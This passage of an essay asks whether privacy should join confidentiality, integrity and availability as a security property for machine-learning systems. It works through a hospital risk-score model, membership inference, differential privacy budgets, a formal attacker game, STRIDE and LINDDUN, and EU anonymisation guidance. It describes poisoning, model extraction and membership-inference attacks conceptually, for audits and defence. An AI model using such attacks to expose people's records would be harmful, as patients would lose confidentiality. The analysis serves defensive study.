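With $p = 15/16$, the error falls below 1 per cent once more than about 670 records match, and a snooper can no longer be sure whether Dodd's record was in the sample. The wording of the query determines the sample, so a snooper gains nothing by asking the same question twice and averaging the answers. Denning saw that the snooper could still reword the question, a problem that differential privacy later dealt with by counting every answer against a privacy budget.

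This history is strong evidence for the view that privacy is already part of confidentiality. Confidentiality research clearly covered more than who may open a file. *The Tracker* described people who use permitted answers to learn forbidden facts nearly forty years before Shokri and colleagues attacked Google's models. It lists confidentiality among its keywords and calls a successful inference a "compromise" of the database.

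It is less clear that these researchers thought of confidentiality and privacy as one thing. In 1983, Denning and Schlorer's *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* described the goal as protecting the privacy of the individuals in the data. *Optimal Disclosure Limitation Strategy in Statistical Databases*, a later article on using noise against trackers, describes it as protecting confidentiality. The researchers seem to have used the words interchangeably. But *Data Security* treated inference separately because the other three kinds of control didn't solve it. Denning and Schlorer also judged inference controls partly by how much useful information they destroyed, which is not how people judge access controls. Someone who wants a privacy class in a taxonomy of attacks could point to the same facts.

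Inference control also didn't restrict how a database's owner used the data. Denning and Schlorer mention a hospital database in which doctors can open patients' records and administrators can see only statistics. Their methods would stop an administrator from working out one patient's diagnosis, but wouldn't stop the hospital from using the diagnoses for marketing.

### Leakage in bits

A second branch of confidentiality research, quantitative information flow, treats secrecy as a matter of degree. Its researchers ask how much an output helps someone guess a secret. In a version that Geoffrey Smith proposed in 2009,

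$$\text{leakage} = \log_2 \frac{\text{chance of guessing the secret after seeing the output}}{\text{chance of guessing it before}}$$

A thief with a stolen bank card has a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing its four-digit PIN. After one try at a cash machine, the thief's chance of naming the PIN is 2 in 10,000, because the try may succeed, and if it fails there is one fewer number to choose from. This doubling means the machine has leaked one bit while working exactly as the bank intended. Some leakage is unavoidable because the machine has to show customers whether they typed the right number. Banks therefore limit the number of tries, which works rather like a privacy budget.

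Differential privacy puts a ceiling on this kind of leakage. Let the secret be whether the neighbour's record was in the training data, and ignore the allowance $\delta$. Including the record can multiply the probability of any output by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, so seeing the output can't multiply the chance of a correct guess by more than that. The leakage is then at most

$$\varepsilon \log_2 e \approx 1.44\,\varepsilon \text{ bits}$$

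or about 0.14 bits at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. In 2011, Mário Alvim, Catuscia Palamidessi and others proved related limits for whole databases. A supporter of a fourth property therefore can't argue that confidentiality is all or nothing while privacy comes in degrees.

A low average leakage does not guarantee differential privacy. Suppose a program publishes nothing 99 times out of 100 and otherwise announces whether the neighbour was on the addiction ward. For someone who starts out with even odds, the chance of guessing right rises from 50 to 50.5 per cent, a leakage of about 0.014 bits. But the program can announce that the neighbour was there only if he was, so no finite $\varepsilon$ covers it unless $\delta$ allows for the 1 per cent chance of an announcement. Smith's measure averages over all the program's possible outputs, so a rare but complete disclosure about the neighbour adds little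 to it.

Researchers have since added worst-case measures to quantitative information flow, so the difference is which measure people choose. The bank might reasonably care about its average loss over a million cards, while a patient might reasonably care more about the worst case because they have only one medical history.

### One game for all three properties

In *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) give more recent support for the triad of confidentiality, integrity and availability. They call it "still the most meaningful notion" for both the safety and the security of AI systems, and combine all three properties in a single game between a system and an attacker.

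Their model of an AI system has one procedure for training and another for answering prompts. A rule, $\phi$, accepts or rejects each combination of prompt, context (such as retrieved documents) and result. Depending on the version of the game, the attacker may see the parameters, tamper with the training data, plant text in the context, or only send queries. The attacker wins by getting a result that $\phi$ rejects. The result might disclose a secret, be false, or be useless to the person who asked. A second rule excludes trivial wins, such as training a model to say that elephants can fly and then asking it whether they can.

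The single game doesn't show that three properties are enough. It combines different requirements by joining them with "and", and privacy could be one more:

$$\phi = \phi_C \wedge \phi_I \wedge \phi_A \wedge \phi_P$$

Villa and colleagues themselves recommend splitting $\phi$ into parts and building a component for each, such as one model that proposes answers and another that filters them. They prove that if the two components work correctly with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the combined system works correctly with probability at least $p_1 + p_2 - 1$. Confidentiality and availability also fit into the same game but are different properties, so fitting into one game doesn't make privacy and confidentiality the same.

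The game also handles membership inference poorly, although Villa and colleagues list it as an attack on confidentiality. The hospital's model gave the patient with the rare combination of illnesses a 45 per cent risk, which is an acceptable answer whether or not the model was trained on her record. The answer is a leak because of its relation to the training data, so no rule that, like $\phi$, depends only on the prompt, the context and the result can distinguish a leaking answer from a harmless one.

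For membership inference they use a different game, taken from earlier work. The attacker chooses all but one of $n$ training records and offers two candidates for the last one. After training, the attacker has to say which candidate the developer used. Let $\alpha$ be the amount by which the best attacker's chance of being right exceeds one half. Villa and colleagues prove that a very small $\alpha$ makes a model useless. Their example classifies pictures of cats and dogs, but the argument works equally well for patients who did or did not return to hospital:

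1. Train a model on $n$ correctly labelled records. It classifies a new patient correctly with probability $p$.
2. Reverse one label and train again. The probability that the model gives the same answer as before can change by at most $2\alpha$, or an attacker could use the change to win more often than $\alpha$ allows.
3. Reverse the other labels one at a time. After all $n$ reversals, the probability has changed by at most $2n\alpha$.
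4. Every label is now wrong. If the training procedure treats the two labels alike, the model gives the correct answer with probability $1-p$.

The difference between $p$ and $1-p$ is therefore at most $2n\alpha$, so

$$p \le \tfrac{1}{2} + n\alpha$$

Cryptographers normally want $\alpha$ to be so small that even $n\alpha$ is negligible, but the model would then do hardly better than a coin toss. Villa and colleagues conclude that the current approach to protecting training data is incompatible with a useful model.

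That conclusion is too broad. With 1,000 patients, the theorem permits a perfect model once $\alpha$ reaches 0.0005, which means an attacker is right 50.05 per cent of the time. Even the strict budget of $\varepsilon = 0.1$ lets an attacker be right up to about 55 per cent of the time, because swapping one candidate for the other counts as a removal and an addition. The proof therefore sets no limit on how accurate the hospital's model could be with that budget. It confirms Dwork's point that a useful model can't offer the secrecy of a cipher. Differential privacy does make models perform worse, but the evidence for that is experimental, such as VaultGemma's test scores.

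### Leaving private data out

Villa and colleagues consider it overkill to protect every training record. They suggest that developers either remove private data before training, or fine-tune a model on private data and show its answers only to authorised people. Developers could also add a condition to $\phi$ that blocks answers containing confidential information.

Private data has to be recognised before it can be removed, and Villa and colleagues acknowledge that this is a separate classification problem. It is manageable for a phone number in a news article, but much harder for remarks that identify a person only in combination, as the hook turn in Melbourne did. The hospital network would have to remove all its data, because every record is somebody's medical history.

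The second suggestion works when everyone who may query the model may also read what it was trained on. Doctors on one ward could safely share a model trained on that ward's files. But the partner clinics may not read the network's records, so the network would have to deny them access to the model. In its blog series *How AI forces us to expand our thinking about basic cybersecurity concepts*, the security company NVISO similarly recommends giving an AI system no more access to data than its users have, and concedes that this limits the quality of the answers.

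NVISO uses the term "confidentiality" to cover privacy attacks such as membership inference. One of its examples is an attack of this kind on a model trained on patient records, which a hospital sells outside healthcare providers access to. NVISO also extends confidentiality to conclusions that people could reach only by using confidential data. It thinks the best protection is not to train on real records at all, but accepts that hospitals have to weigh this against better healthcare.

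The dispute about a fourth property arose because machine learning lets people query records they aren't allowed to see. The network can end the leak by removing the records or cutting off the people's access, which is sometimes the right decision, for instance if the model isn't very useful. But if it keeps both, it still needs a way to decide how much the model may reveal. Blocking answers that contain confidential information doesn't provide one, because a risk score doesn't appear to contain any.

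### Where would the list stop?

Someone has to define each property on the list, choose safeguards for it and check them. If two properties overlap, people may record the same failure twice. A defender of the three-pillar list can add that privacy is unlikely to be the last property proposed for it.

The NIST taxonomy already has a misuse class for generative AI. NVISO proposes six properties, adding transparency, traceability and non-repudiation to the triad. Transparency means making an AI system's data and decisions clear to its users, and traceability means being able to document how developers built the system and how it reached its results. NVISO's list omits privacy, which is a reason not to assume that privacy is the natural fourth pillar. *Requirements and Technology for Computer Security* sorts security policies under secrecy, integrity, availability and accountability. Together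 with Parker's three additions, these proposals would make a list of about a dozen items.

In November 2002, Congress enacted a definition of information security that added authentication to the usual three properties, as the U.S. Code (2012) shows. Three weeks later, it passed another definition, also in the U.S. Code, with only the usual three. Congress has since repealed both sets of provisions, as the contents pages of the U.S. Code (2024) show, and the definition now in force has three properties, with authenticity under integrity. This is a decent precedent for absorbing a fourth property into an existing one, but it gives little support to the fear of an endless list, because the fourth item never led to a fifth.

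If wanting a shorter list were enough reason to leave privacy out, it would also be enough to shorten the triad. Villa and colleagues need only $\phi$, and a single requirement that "the system does what it should" would cover everything. People keep confidentiality, integrity and availability separate because they fail in different ways and need different safeguards. Privacy deserves a place beside them if its failures are also different and need different safeguards.

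NVISO's additions show that this test can exclude candidates. NVISO mainly argues that machine learning is less predictable than ordinary computing, which is a good reason to check a model's quality. But a bank could use a lending model that nobody can explain and still keep it secure against every attack. Transparency would then be a duty to the bank's customers rather than a part of the model's security. The same objection applies to much of privacy in the broad sense.

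### A dilemma for the fourth property

A defender of the three existing pillars can argue that privacy has no failures of its own for a security team to prevent. If a privacy failure has an attacker, someone has learned a fact about a person without permission, which looks like a failure of confidentiality. If there is no attacker, as when the hospital network sells its risk scores, the failure looks like misconduct by the operator rather than a lapse in security.

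Villa and colleagues draw similar boundaries. Their attackers include users, third parties and people who tamper with the supply of training data, but not the company that runs the system. They class failures without an attacker as safety problems. They note that, without regulation, the developer or provider decides what counts as acceptable behaviour, so a provider whose $\phi$ allowed the sale of risk scores could sell them without losing any game.

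The dilemma has to account for accidents before it is worth testing. When the recruiter's assistant passed on a background check, there was no attacker and the operator had not misbehaved. Security has always covered such accidents. A clerk who sends a patient's file to the wrong address breaches confidentiality, and the federal definition does not require intent. A better dividing line is whether information reaches someone who shouldn't have it. If it does, the failure is one of confidentiality; otherwise it is a matter of the operator's conduct.

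#### Membership inference

By that distinction, the clinician's discovery about the neighbour is a matter of confidentiality, because the clinician used permitted questions to infer something they weren't allowed to know, just as the snooper did with Dodd's salary.

To act on this, the network would need an unusual kind of confidentiality requirement. For example, it might require that nobody with a query account can identify more than 0.3 per cent of the training patients at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent. The network could meet this requirement by training with a privacy budget of 1, or gather evidence by attacking its own model. A security team could file the requirement under confidentiality, but couldn't check it by reviewing access permissions.

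This classification can change, however, because it depends on what the network has authorised. Suppose the managers learn of the leak, decide that accurate scores justify it, and change their policy to accept whatever the model's answers reveal. The same attack on the same model now gives the clinician only what the owner has agreed to disclose. The failure then lies in the operator's conduct rather than in confidentiality, although the neighbour's complaint is the same.

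The defender's best reply is that owners alone don't decide what is authorised. Federal law counts an event as a security incident if it jeopardises confidentiality, integrity or availability "without lawful authority", and a hospital can't give itself lawful authority by changing its policy. The leak would then be a breach of confidentiality wherever the law forbids it. But this means the same model could breach confidentiality in Europe and not in a country without data protection rules.

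#### The operator as the adversary

Security engineers sometimes treat operators as attackers, although the other half of the dilemma assumes that operators aren't. End-to-end encryption, for example, hides messages from the company that delivers them, and many people would call it one of the great successes of computer security.

Statisticians have a similar method for surveys, called randomised response. Suppose the network wants to know how many patients have a drinking problem, and the patients don't trust it. Each patient secretly tosses a coin. On heads, the patient answers truthfully. On tails, the patient tosses again and answers yes for heads and no for tails. A patient with a drinking problem says yes 75 per cent of the time and any other patient 25 per cent, so a yes proves little about anyone. If 40 per cent of all patients say yes, the network can still estimate the true share:

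$$2 \times (0.40 - 0.25) = 0.30$$

The ratio between 75 and 25 per cent is 3, so each answer has a privacy budget of $\ln 3$, or about 1.1, against the network itself. The defender can fairly call this confidentiality with the network as the outsider. But after changing who counts as the adversary, the defender faces the other half of the dilemma.

Some privacy failures involve an attacker but don't breach confidentiality, integrity or availability. They can arise when people can't withhold data because the operator needs it, as when patients share their histories with the health network that treats them. Suppose the network falsely tells a former patient that it has erased her record, and goes on training models with it. If she regards the network as an adversary, this failure has an attacker, yet nobody learns anything new about her, and the data remains accurate and available.

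The defender could insist that security means protecting a system on its owner's behalf, which makes her complaint a matter for a regulator. Most security teams work this way, but that definition fits poorly with end-to-end encryption, whose users want protection from the service's owner. US law takes an intermediate position. Its definition of an incident, which the Federal Privacy Council repeats in its glossary, also includes violations of law and of acceptable use policies, whether or not they jeopardise any of the three properties. An agency that unlawfully kept her record might therefore have a security incident even if confidentiality, integrity and availability were all intact.

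The defender could instead extend confidentiality to cover keeping and using information without permission. The statute's reference to unauthorised use gives some support for this. Confidentiality would then mean roughly what others mean by privacy. The network would still need a way to check that a record's influence was gone from its models, and neither access control nor inference control provides one.

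## What changes in practice when privacy is listed separately?

A hospital network could pass a security review while still training on a record it claims to have erased, because reviewers tend to look for the failures on their list. The review usually produces a threat model, which describes what the owner wants to protect, who might attack it and how, and what would stop them. The network could review its readmission model under three sets of definitions: the triad with confidentiality read narrowly, the triad plus privacy, and the triad with confidentiality read broadly.

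### The triad read narrowly

On a narrow reading, confidentiality covers only who can open, intercept or copy the network's data and its model.

| Asset | Threat | Control | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient archive | A thief or a curious employee reads records | Encryption and access rights | Try to open a record from an account without permission |
| Clinics' queries and the logs | Someone intercepts or reads patients' details | Encryption and access rights | Try to read traffic and logs as an outsider |
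| Parameters | A vendor copies the model through queries | Query limits | Try to build a copy without exceeding the limit |
| Readmission reports | A clinic files false reports | Poisoning checks against admission records | Plant false reports in a test copy and count how many the checks catch |
| Risk scores | A clinic changes a billing code to lower a score | Input checks and adversarial training | Search for small changes that push scores under the threshold |
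| Query service | Junk requests block clinicians | Query limits and spare capacity | Flood a test server |

*Cybersecurity Aspects of Artificial Intelligence* is a training chapter from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the EU's national data protection authorities. The chapter applies the triad in much the same way. In one example, a hacker adds mislabelled exams to a hospital's database, and the diagnostic model then clears patients who are ill.

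The network could pass every test in the table and still let a clinician find out that a neighbour was on the addiction ward. Query limits were designed for a different attack, copying the model, which can take thousands of queries. Checking whether the network trained on one neighbour's record may take only one query, because the attacker trains the shadow models elsewhere. A limit of 200 queries a day would therefore slow the vendor considerably without slowing the clinician.

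### Adding privacy

If the network adds privacy in the broad sense, its review gains at least four rows.

| Threat | Control | Test |
|---|---|---|
| A clinician learns from a score that a neighbour was a past patient | Removing duplicate records, rounding scores or noisy training | A membership inference audit at a false-positive rate of 0.1% |
| Someone invents a better attack after the audit | A stated privacy budget, such as $\varepsilon = 1$ per patient | Check the noise settings and the total budget across training runs |
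| The data team trains a late-payment model on treatment records | A register of permitted purposes for each dataset | Compare a sample of training jobs with the register and with what the network told patients |
| A record still influences the model after the patient asks for its erasure | A deletion procedure with a deadline for retraining | Enter an invented patient in a test system, request erasure, and trace the record through backups, training files and models |

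The audit needs more patients than one might expect. Suppose the network requires that no attack identify more than 0.3 per cent of its training patients at that false-positive rate. If an attack finds none of $m$ patients tested, the highest rate $p$ that is still plausible at 95 per cent confidence satisfies

$$(1-p)^m = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{m}$$

With 1,000 training patients, $p$ is about 0.3 per cent, so the network could confirm that it meets its own requirement only if the attack identified none of them. By the same arithmetic, confirming a false-positive rate below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 patients outside the training data, none of them wrongly flagged as members. A small hospital may not have that many to spare. It could instead train 50 models on random halves of 2,000 records, which would provide 50,000 tests on members and 50,000 on non-members.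 But repeated tests on the same patient are not independent, and they measure the training procedure rather than the model in use.

A low average leak rate can also hide one exposed patient. Galdon Clavell and colleagues grade an AI system by its worst result instead of its average, and measure leaks separately for each type of personal data. They add that in regulated settings a single leak of identifying data may deserve a worse grade, whatever the overall rate. The network could follow this approach by testing separately for leaks about patients with rare combinations of illnesses.

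To check the privacy budget, a reviewer needs to know whether it covers all of a patient's records together or only each record separately. The reviewer should also count trial runs on the patients' data toward the budget if the results influenced the final model's settings.

Purpose is harder to test because an employee can state a false one. Software can refuse a training job whose stated purpose isn't in the register, but a person still has to check what the resulting model is for.

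### Reading confidentiality broadly

In a third review, the network could drop the privacy heading and define confidentiality as preventing anyone from learning something without permission, including by inference.

| Check | Narrow triad | Broad confidentiality | Triad plus privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption, access rights, query limits and poisoning checks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Membership inference audit | No | Yes | Yes |
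| Stated privacy budget | No | Yes, if the team wants a guarantee as well as a test | Yes |
| Purpose check | No | Only if confidentiality also covers unauthorised use | Yes |
| Deletion procedure | No | Only as a way to leave less data for a thief | Yes |

The broad definition therefore justifies the two checks for leaks about as well as a separate privacy heading does. Some organisations already work this way. According to Mondaq's *Inside the EDPS AI Risk Management Framework for EU EUIs*, the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, classes attacks that reconstruct training data as a security threat, alongside breaches of stored data and insecure interfaces. The Supervisor deals with erasure and people's other rights separately. In its guide *Data Security within AI Environments* (2025), the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, includes differential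 privacy and tells readers to apply the triad differently to AI.

A broad definition only helps if reviewers act on it. The EDPB's training chapter describes attacks that recover patients' details from a medical model, but it gives only general advice, which is to build a threat model, use several layers of defence, and consider abandoning the system if the remaining risk is too high. A team could follow all of this without ever measuring how many patients an attacker can identify. A separate privacy heading might prompt someone to add that measurement, but so might a better checklist under confidentiality.

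### Separate methods for finding threats

Security engineers often find threats with STRIDE, a 1999 method from Microsoft. They check a diagram of the system for six kinds of threat: spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action one took), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining permissions one shouldn't have). Tampering, information disclosure and denial of service correspond to integrity, confidentiality and availability. The other three correspond to authentication, non-repudiation and authorisation, so engineers have long worked with more than three properties without adding privacy.

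Researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium developed a counterpart for privacy, LINDDUN, around 2010. Its name comes from seven kinds of threat:

- linking data about the same person
- identifying a person
- non-repudiation, where a person can't deny something
- detecting that a person is involved in something
- data disclosure, which includes collecting or sharing more than necessary
- unawareness and unintervenability, where people don't know what happens to their data or can't influence it
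- non-compliance with laws and policies.

Membership inference is an example of what LINDDUN calls detecting, because the clinician learns that the neighbour was involved without opening a file. An engineer using STRIDE could record it as information disclosure. But STRIDE has no natural category for the late-payment model or the failure to erase a record, while LINDDUN covers both.

STRIDE and LINDDUN conflict over non-repudiation. A security engineer wants a signed log of every query, so that a clinician can't deny having looked up the neighbour. But the same log proves that the neighbour is a patient at the clinic, which he may want to be able to deny. An engineer who used only STRIDE would count the log as an improvement. The network probably still needs the log, but could keep it for less time and let fewer people read it. This conflict is a good reason to consider privacy separately,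 though a single "privacy" heading would leave reviewers to work out for themselves the distinctions that LINDDUN makes with its seven categories.

### Separate frameworks and certificates

NIST has a similar pair of documents. Version 2.0 of its Cybersecurity Framework, from 2024, organises security work into six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Its Privacy Framework, from 2020, has functions for identifying privacy risks, governing them, controlling how an organisation processes data, communicating with people about it, and protecting the data. The two overlap most in protection. The Privacy Framework also covers harm from processing that the organisation intended, such as the late-payment model. In April 2025, NIST published a draft of version 1.1 of the Privacy Framework, which brings it closer to version 2.0 of the Cybersecurity Framework and adds material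 on AI.

ISO and IEC, which also have separate guidance on AI security and AI privacy, have moved their management standards for security and privacy further apart. ISO/IEC 27001 sets requirements for managing information security, and organisations that meet them can get a certificate. The 2019 edition of ISO/IEC 27701 extended that standard to privacy, so an organisation needed ISO/IEC 27001 as a base. The 2025 edition stands alone, so an organisation can now get a privacy certificate without a security one.

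These pairs support treating privacy as a separate discipline more than as a fourth security property. They give privacy its own goals, methods and often staff, instead of adding an item to a security review. But standards bodies also divide documents to suit their committees and customers, so the division is weak evidence that the concepts are distinct.

In European law, security is part of data protection. Article 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to protect personal data with security appropriate to the risk, and the EDPB's training chapter calls security an integral part of protecting personal data. A lawyer might therefore ask why privacy should be a pillar of security.

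Training is also divided by profession. The EDPB commissioned two courses on AI. Glerean's *Fundamentals of Secure AI Systems with Personal Data* is for security professionals and developers, and Almada's *Law & Compliance in AI Security & Data Protection* is for the officers who oversee compliance with data protection law. Both courses cover security and personal data. The two groups need some shared training because both deal with leaks through permitted queries.

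### What European authorities require before a model counts as anonymous

Data protection authorities may ask for evidence about such leaks whichever heading the network lists them under. The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, so developers have a strong incentive to claim that their models are anonymous. In September 2024 the Irish authority asked the EDPB when a model counts as anonymous, and the EDPB answered that December in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024).

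According to the opinion, a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. The likelihood of two things must be insignificant:

1. Someone extracts personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model, including by methods that give only probable answers.
2. Someone obtains such data from the model's answers to queries, intentionally or not.

Authorities must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify people. They decide case by case after reviewing the developer's documents. *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, lists four kinds of evidence: the model's design, analysis of the model, tests, and documentation. A developer can show, for example, that it collected less personal data, made people harder to identify, or tested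 the model against state-of-the-art attacks.

The hospital network's access rights would not be enough evidence, because the clinicians who query the model are authorised. A membership inference audit and a strict privacy budget would be much better evidence. But the EDPB did not set a numerical threshold for "insignificant", so the network could not be sure that an authority would accept a budget of $\varepsilon = 1$.

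The words "intentionally or not" cover a clinician who comes across a past patient's details by accident as well as one who looks for them. The EDPB's training chapter, by contrast, defines cybersecurity as protection against deliberate interference, so a security team using that definition might not test for accidents.

The opinion treats leaks and misuse of data as separate problems. Suppose the network trained the late-payment model unlawfully but can demonstrate that the finished model is anonymous. If running the model involves no personal data, the EDPB considers that the GDPR does not apply to its operation and that the unlawful training should not affect this. Scoring a current patient does involve personal data, so the network would still need a lawful basis for each score. The authority would judge that separately from the training. A strict privacy budget could help the network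 show that the model is anonymous, but it would not make the original use of the records lawful. This supports keeping the purpose check separate from the tests for leaks.

If the model does retain personal data, the authority should also consider whether a clinic that runs its own copy made an appropriate check that the network had not developed the model unlawfully. For that check, the clinic would need to know where the data came from, which it could not learn by testing the model's accuracy or access rights.

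### Later guidance and a possible change in the law

Whether data counts as anonymous may soon depend more explicitly on who holds it. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) adopted a draft of its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), meant to replace guidance from 2014. Public consultation is open until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). The same dataset can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another, depending on what each can realistically do with it, as the law firm Sidley explains in *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). The EU's Court of Justice endorsed this approach in 2025.

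Under the draft, the hospital's model could count as anonymous for a distant software company but not for a partner clinic that holds the neighbour's file. An audit would then have to state what the attacker knows. The membership inference game assumes the attacker has the person's full record, which is realistic for the clinic but probably not for the software company.

The European Commission has also proposed redefining personal data in its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. In February 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor jointly expressed what the National Law Review calls "marked unease" about the redefinition. The EU institutions were still negotiating the package when the consultation opened in July, according to *EDPB Draft Guidelines on Anonymization and AI Web Scraping Spotlight Re-Identification Risks* (2026), a blog post by the vendor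 Captain Compliance.

A narrower legal definition of personal data could take some models outside the GDPR. If the network audits its model only to satisfy that law, it might then stop auditing, although the clinician could still learn just as much about the neighbour. A requirement in the network's own security review would not depend on the legal definition.

### What practitioners report

Two recent studies show how people who build software think about security and privacy, but neither tested whether listing privacy separately changes what they do.

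*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 professionals in security or machine learning. Participants were more concerned about confidentiality and integrity than about availability, and they rated information disclosure and tampering as the most critical STRIDE threats.

Eight participants with experience of neural networks also chose the attack that best described the danger to such models. Five chose poisoning, two chose altered inputs, and one chose reverse engineering a model to extract information. Nobody chose an option about violating privacy regulations through a fault in the training data. This is weak evidence that security professionals overlook privacy, because the option was oddly worded and membership inference was not on the list. In open answers, some participants named the privacy of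 training data as a weakness they had seen, and one mentioned indirect access to private information.

Kakkad and colleagues also report that participants with a background in cybersecurity were more concerned about attacks on machine learning. However, this result comes from a question about whether machine learning is essential in today's computing, which did not measure concern about attacks. In their other study, they gave 15 students two exercises, training a text classifier and poisoning a chatbot. Twelve students solved the first and none solved the second. Neither exercise involved a leak, so the results provide little evidence about privacy.

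Iwaya and colleagues provide better evidence on how companies divide the work. Of their 30 participants, who came from 29 companies, only six had security or privacy among their main tasks. Eighteen defined privacy as keeping data secure and undisclosed, while nine emphasised people's control over their data. Sixteen used no privacy engineering method, and very few mentioned LINDDUN or STRIDE.

Sixteen participants also described data as anonymised when they had only replaced names with codes or removed identifiers. A company that makes this mistake might never look for leaks, because it believes its data no longer relate to identifiable people. The interviews took place between August 2020 and January 2021, so practice may have improved since.

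### The costs of separating and merging

Separate reviews can duplicate work. A security team and a data protection officer may both want to know whether clinicians can identify past patients, and without coordination each may commission an audit. The network can avoid much of this duplication by running one test and using the result for both reviews. Galdon Clavell and colleagues map their test for leaks of personal data to seven outside frameworks, including the EU AI Act's provision on confidentiality attacks. The mapping is their own, so a regulator might not accept it, but it shows that one experiment can address several requirements.

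Divided responsibility is a more serious risk. Iwaya and colleagues interviewed practitioners, nineteen of whom said their organisation had a dedicated team for security and privacy, often a legal or security team. Only eight mentioned a dedicated arrangement for privacy, sometimes a single officer or an outside consultant. One engineer told them, "I don't have to worry too much about studying Laws myself."

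Security engineers can reasonably leave a question such as whether the network may keep records for ten years to a lawyer. But a lawyer can't usually run a likelihood-ratio attack or check the noise in a training program. If the engineers hand over everything called privacy, the lawyer may approve the documents while nobody tests the model.

Merging privacy into security has the opposite problem. Another participant said that privacy was always part of security at their company, and that colleagues wouldn't know what to say if asked to name their privacy controls. One interview can't show how common this is, but such a company might not test for a leak like the hospital's, because the leak could happen even with every existing control working.

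A separate entry at least makes a missing test visible. Galdon Clavell and colleagues list leaks of one customer's data to another as a distinct way for personal data to escape, but they have no test for such leaks yet. Their method shows this gap as an empty slot, so an auditor can see that the work remains to be done.

The entries still need to be reviewed together, because a change that fixes one problem can worsen another. If the security team adopts adversarial training to stop clinics from manipulating scores, past patients may become easier to identify. A privacy audit from the previous month would then cover a model the network no longer uses, and someone on the security team would have to know that the audit needs repeating.
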